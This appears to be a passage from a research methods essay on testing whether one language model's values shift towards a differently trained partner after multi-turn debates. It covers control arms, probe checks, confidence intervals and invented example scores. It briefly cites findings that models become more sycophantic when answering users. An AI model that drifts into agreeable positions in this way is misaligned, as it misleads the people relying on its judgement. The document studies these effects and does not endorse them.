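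A total that ignores direction can also grow when copies change in random directions. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire without random sampling, the largest changes were rises in extraversion and neuroticism in one scenario and falls in agreeableness and openness in the other. A study of A needs a signed score, so that movements towards and away from B's values can cancel out.

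### A conversation with a copy as the baseline

When A talks to a copy of itself, it has a conversation partner but no contact with B. Ko and Geiping (2026) used this baseline in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Their models came from different developers, so they were differently trained in the ordinary sense. Pairs of models debated 20 topics, including school uniforms, for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Each model also debated a copy of itself under the same rules.

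The researchers used a separate text encoder to turn each reply into a vector. They measured the pull of a partner as

*α* = (*m* − *s*(A))·(*s*(B) − *s*(A)) / ‖*s*(B) − *s*(A)‖²

Here *s*(A) is the vector for A's last reply after debating its own copy, *s*(B) is the same for B, and *m* is the vector for A's last reply after debating B. An *α* of 0 means A has not moved along the line towards B, and 1 means it has moved the full distance. The average *α* was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano but only 0.27 for Claude Haiku.

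Chance can produce a positive pull because *s*(A) appears in both differences. Suppose A's replies usually end at (0, 0), but its one debate with its copy ended at (0, 1), so *s*(A) is (0, 1). If *s*(B) is (2, 0) and A ends at its usual (0, 0) after debating B, the formula gives 1/5, or 0.2, although B had no effect. Treating a second set of debates between copies as if they were debates with B would show how much pull to expect by chance. Ko and Geiping calculated a related baseline for movement off the line between the two models. They observed movement of 0.82, and ordinary differences between topics alone would produce 0.75.

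Matching by topic also changed the results. When the vectors were compared topic by topic, two models ended their debate 23.6% closer together than they ended debates with their own copies. Averaging the vectors over all topics first raised the figure to 44.0%, because it cancelled differences within topics.

The assigned roles don't explain everything, since each model still settled in its own region when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". But the vectors describe wording rather than values. For example, Grok's replies became similar to its partners' while it kept a strongly supportive stance. The same formula could instead use A's activations if A and B share a base model, or their scores on an autonomy test if they don't.

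### What existing studies leave out

No published study appears to combine value directions, a partner trained towards different values, matched controls and behavioural tests on new subjects. The closest studies each have some of these. The table includes *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same simulated society of 50 agents ten times.

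| Study | Partner | Useful control | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | Copies of the same model | Reflection alone | A differently trained partner |
| Ko and Geiping | Models from different developers | Debates between copies | Activations, and tests on new subjects |
| Zheng and colleagues | Copies with different briefings | Private generation | Activations and a differently trained partner |
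| *Model vs. User* | A simulated user with instructions | A user with no value to promote | A trained partner and tests on new subjects |
| Alisch and colleagues | Copies with different personas | Repeated runs from the same start | Value directions and a trained partner |

### Building the full test

The full test of A has four arms, each a group of conversations run under a different condition. All four use the same topics, opening statements and number of turns. The scores below are invented and start from an autonomy score of 0.70.

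| Arm | Score afterwards | What the arm contains |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, with neutral filler in place of a partner's replies | 0.67 | More turns and more thinking |
| A with a copy of A | 0.64 | A debate, but without B |
| A with B | 0.52 | A debate with B |
| A reading the transcript of A and B as an outsider | 0.58 | B's words, without taking part |

A's score fell by 0.18 after it talked to B. Of that drop, 0.03 also appeared when A worked alone, and another 0.03 appeared when A talked to a copy of itself. The remaining 0.12 came from having B as the partner instead of the copy. If B scored 0.24 after talking to its own copy, the pull towards B would be −0.12 / (0.24 − 0.64), or 0.3.

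A's roles also have to match between its conversations with B and those with its copy. If A argues against a rule in half of its conversations with B and for it in the other half, it should do the same with its copy. Conversations without assigned roles would show whether the effect depends on assigning sides.

B may also disagree with A more often than a copy of A would, so the 0.12 could reflect disagreement in general. An extra arm could test this by pairing A with a copy instructed to argue for conformity. If A moves just as far, the arguments are enough to explain the change, whether or not the partner's own values differ from A's. This seems plausible, since Batra and colleagues found that on questions about values, 66–70% of a peer message's influence came from its reasoning and the rest from its stated answer.

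In the outsider arm, A processes the finished transcript with both speakers under neutral names. Two-thirds of the fall in the invented scores appears in this arm, so most of the fall doesn't require A to take part. The remaining third could come from taking part in the conversation or from A recognising the concessions as its own. Batra and colleagues tested the effect of ownership by labelling a reply from another copy of the model as the model's own earlier reply. This moved the model towards that reply's answer 39 to 45 times as far as changing the reply's position in the prompt did.

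The outsider framing can itself change a model's judgement. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), every model was more inclined to judge that an argument would fail to persuade someone when assessing that person's reaction than when taking that person's place. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models took more agreeable or non-committal positions when answering a user than when evaluating the same case independently. The outsider arm therefore needs its own control, in which A reads a conversation between two copies of A.

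After each conversation, a new speaker with no stated opinion asks A the test questions. Each question should go to a separate copy of the finished conversation, so that one answer can't affect the next. Alisch and colleagues similarly save copies of their agents and test them outside the simulation.

### Subtracting unrelated items

B may write more formally than A's copy, which could lower the probe's reading on any subject. As with mean shifts, the researcher can subtract readings on unrelated items, such as questions about recipes, this time comparing B with the copy:

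net change = [value items (B) − value items (copy)] − [unrelated items (B) − unrelated items (copy)]

If readings on unrelated items are 0.04 lower after B than after the copy, the net change is −0.12 − (−0.04) = −0.08. This subtraction may also remove part of a real shift.

Whether −0.08 is convincing depends on how much conversations vary. If the net change varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each arm has 40 conversations, the standard error is

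√(0.2²/40 + 0.2²/40) = 0.045

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to +0.01, so we can't conclude that B had an effect. With 100 conversations per arm, the standard error is 0.028 and the interval runs from about −0.14 to −0.02. If the true effect were 0.08, the smaller study would detect it less than half the time and the larger one about 80% of the time.

The comparison is more precise if each conversation with B is paired with a conversation with the copy that begins with the same topic and opening statement. If the results within pairs correlated at 0.5, 40 pairs would give a standard error of 0.032, which would be small enough to exclude zero here.

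### Why the conversation is the unit

Asking more questions after each conversation takes much less compute than running more conversations, but it doesn't replace them. Every question asked after one conversation follows the same transcript, so if B happened to make an unusually good argument, it could affect all the answers.

Suppose each conversation's result is the average of 50 readings, one per question, and readings within a conversation have a standard deviation of 0.5. Random variation between questions then contributes only 0.005 of the 0.04 variance between conversation averages. With 40 conversations per arm, doubling the number of questions would reduce the standard error of the net change from 0.045 to 0.043, while doubling the number of conversations would reduce it to 0.032. Treating the 2,000 readings in each arm as independent would understate the standard error as 0.017,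 so a net change of −0.08 would appear to be 4.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.8.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related observations, according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited by *evalci* (2026), a software package for analysing evaluations.

Turns within a conversation are not independent either. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested associations between 66 measures and three kinds of label in 202 conversations between people and language models. Of the 65 associations that passed the usual test, 30 failed when the analysis accounted for dependence between turns and resampled whole conversations. The size of the problem varies between datasets, since one user supplied 79% of these data and the failure rate was only 0–5% in three public collections of dialogue. Even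 so, readings from A over 20 turns of one conversation form a single trajectory and can't be counted as 20 independent tests.

The choice of unit also limits what the researcher can conclude. A hundred debates about helmets would show an effect on the autonomy score only for helmet debates. Ko and Geiping resample topics for this reason, and a study of A could use 20 topics with five conversations on each. Testing a single B gives little evidence about models trained towards conformity in general, so a conclusion about them would require several partners trained separately.

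### Checking the probe

The change of −0.08 must also be larger than the change along an arbitrary direction. The researcher can project the same activations onto many random directions, but probes trained on shuffled labels are a stricter comparison because they follow the structure of the activations. Batra and colleagues retrained probes for emotions and moral concepts on shuffled labels, and these still separated moral questions from knowledge questions in Qwen, with a median AUROC of 0.685 and a maximum of 0.993. At one layer, a tenth of them exceeded 0.932, so a real probe that scored 0.85 there would be unremarkable. Autonomy probes trained on shuffled labels might likewise separate conversations with B from conversations with a copy, just because the texts differ.

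Steering needs a similar comparison. In *CogBias* (2026), adding random directions reduced models' cognitive biases about as much as adding directions learned for that purpose. Each comparison used only 50 test items per type of bias, which may be too few to detect a modest difference. Even so, a change in A's choices after steering means little unless random directions of the same length have less effect.

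As a positive control, the researcher could fine-tune copies of A on text in which 5%, 25% or 100% of the examples favour conformity, then measure both their choices and their probe readings. The first readout in *Silent Dissent* failed this kind of check. If fine-tuning that lowers the choice score by one point on a ten-point scale also lowers the reading by 0.10, a net change of −0.08 in the reading corresponds to a drop of roughly 0.8 points in the choice score. Adding the probe's direction to the activations would be a poor control, because it would change the reading by construction.

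Prompts could be a quicker way to vary the strength of a value. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that pushed an agent's score for a value as close as possible to 0 or 10. But a prompt puts words about the value into the context, and the probe might respond to those words. Testing fine-tuned copies with an empty context avoids this problem.

The researcher should report readings from both a frozen probe and one refitted on labelled texts that A processes after each conversation, since refitting can erase a real shift along with the drift. In the behavioural test, A should make choices on subjects that the debate never covered, such as opening hours for a park. The researcher should then compare A's choices after talking with B and after talking with the copy, as with the probe readings.

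### Reading the results

In the table, "net change" means that B and the copy still differ after subtracting their difference on unrelated items, and that the remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The reading falls equally with B and with the copy | An effect of debating, not of B |
| The reading falls further with B, but so do unrelated items | A general change, such as a new tone |
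| Net change with B, and as much with a copy told to argue for conformity | An effect of the arguments, without a separate effect of B's training |
| Net change for the frozen probe only | Probe drift, or a change that refitting removed |
| Net change, but shuffled probes move as far | A difference between the texts, not specifically autonomy |
| Net change on both probes, but no change in choices on new subjects | Possible latent transfer, or B's arguments still present in the activations |
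| Choices on new subjects change, but the probe reading doesn't | A behavioural shift that the probe misses |
| Nothing changes, and the probe detects a small known dose | Any shift is probably smaller than that dose |
| Nothing changes, and the probe misses the known dose | No conclusion |
| Net change on both probes and in choices on new subjects, beyond all controls | A temporary value shift caused by B |

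The sixth result needs the most care, and comparing it with the outsider arm helps. If A's reading is just as low when A only reads the transcript, the text alone could explain it. A lower reading when A took part than when it only reads would be better evidence that A changed, though it could still be a role effect.

Even the last result concerns a change that depends on the transcript. To test for a lasting change, the researcher would fine-tune some copies of A on B's side of the conversations and other copies on the side written by A's copy, then test both groups with an empty context. Each fine-tuned copy would count as one observation, however many questions it answered. Each group would need several training runs, because results varied widely between runs in the subliminal learning experiment with cats.
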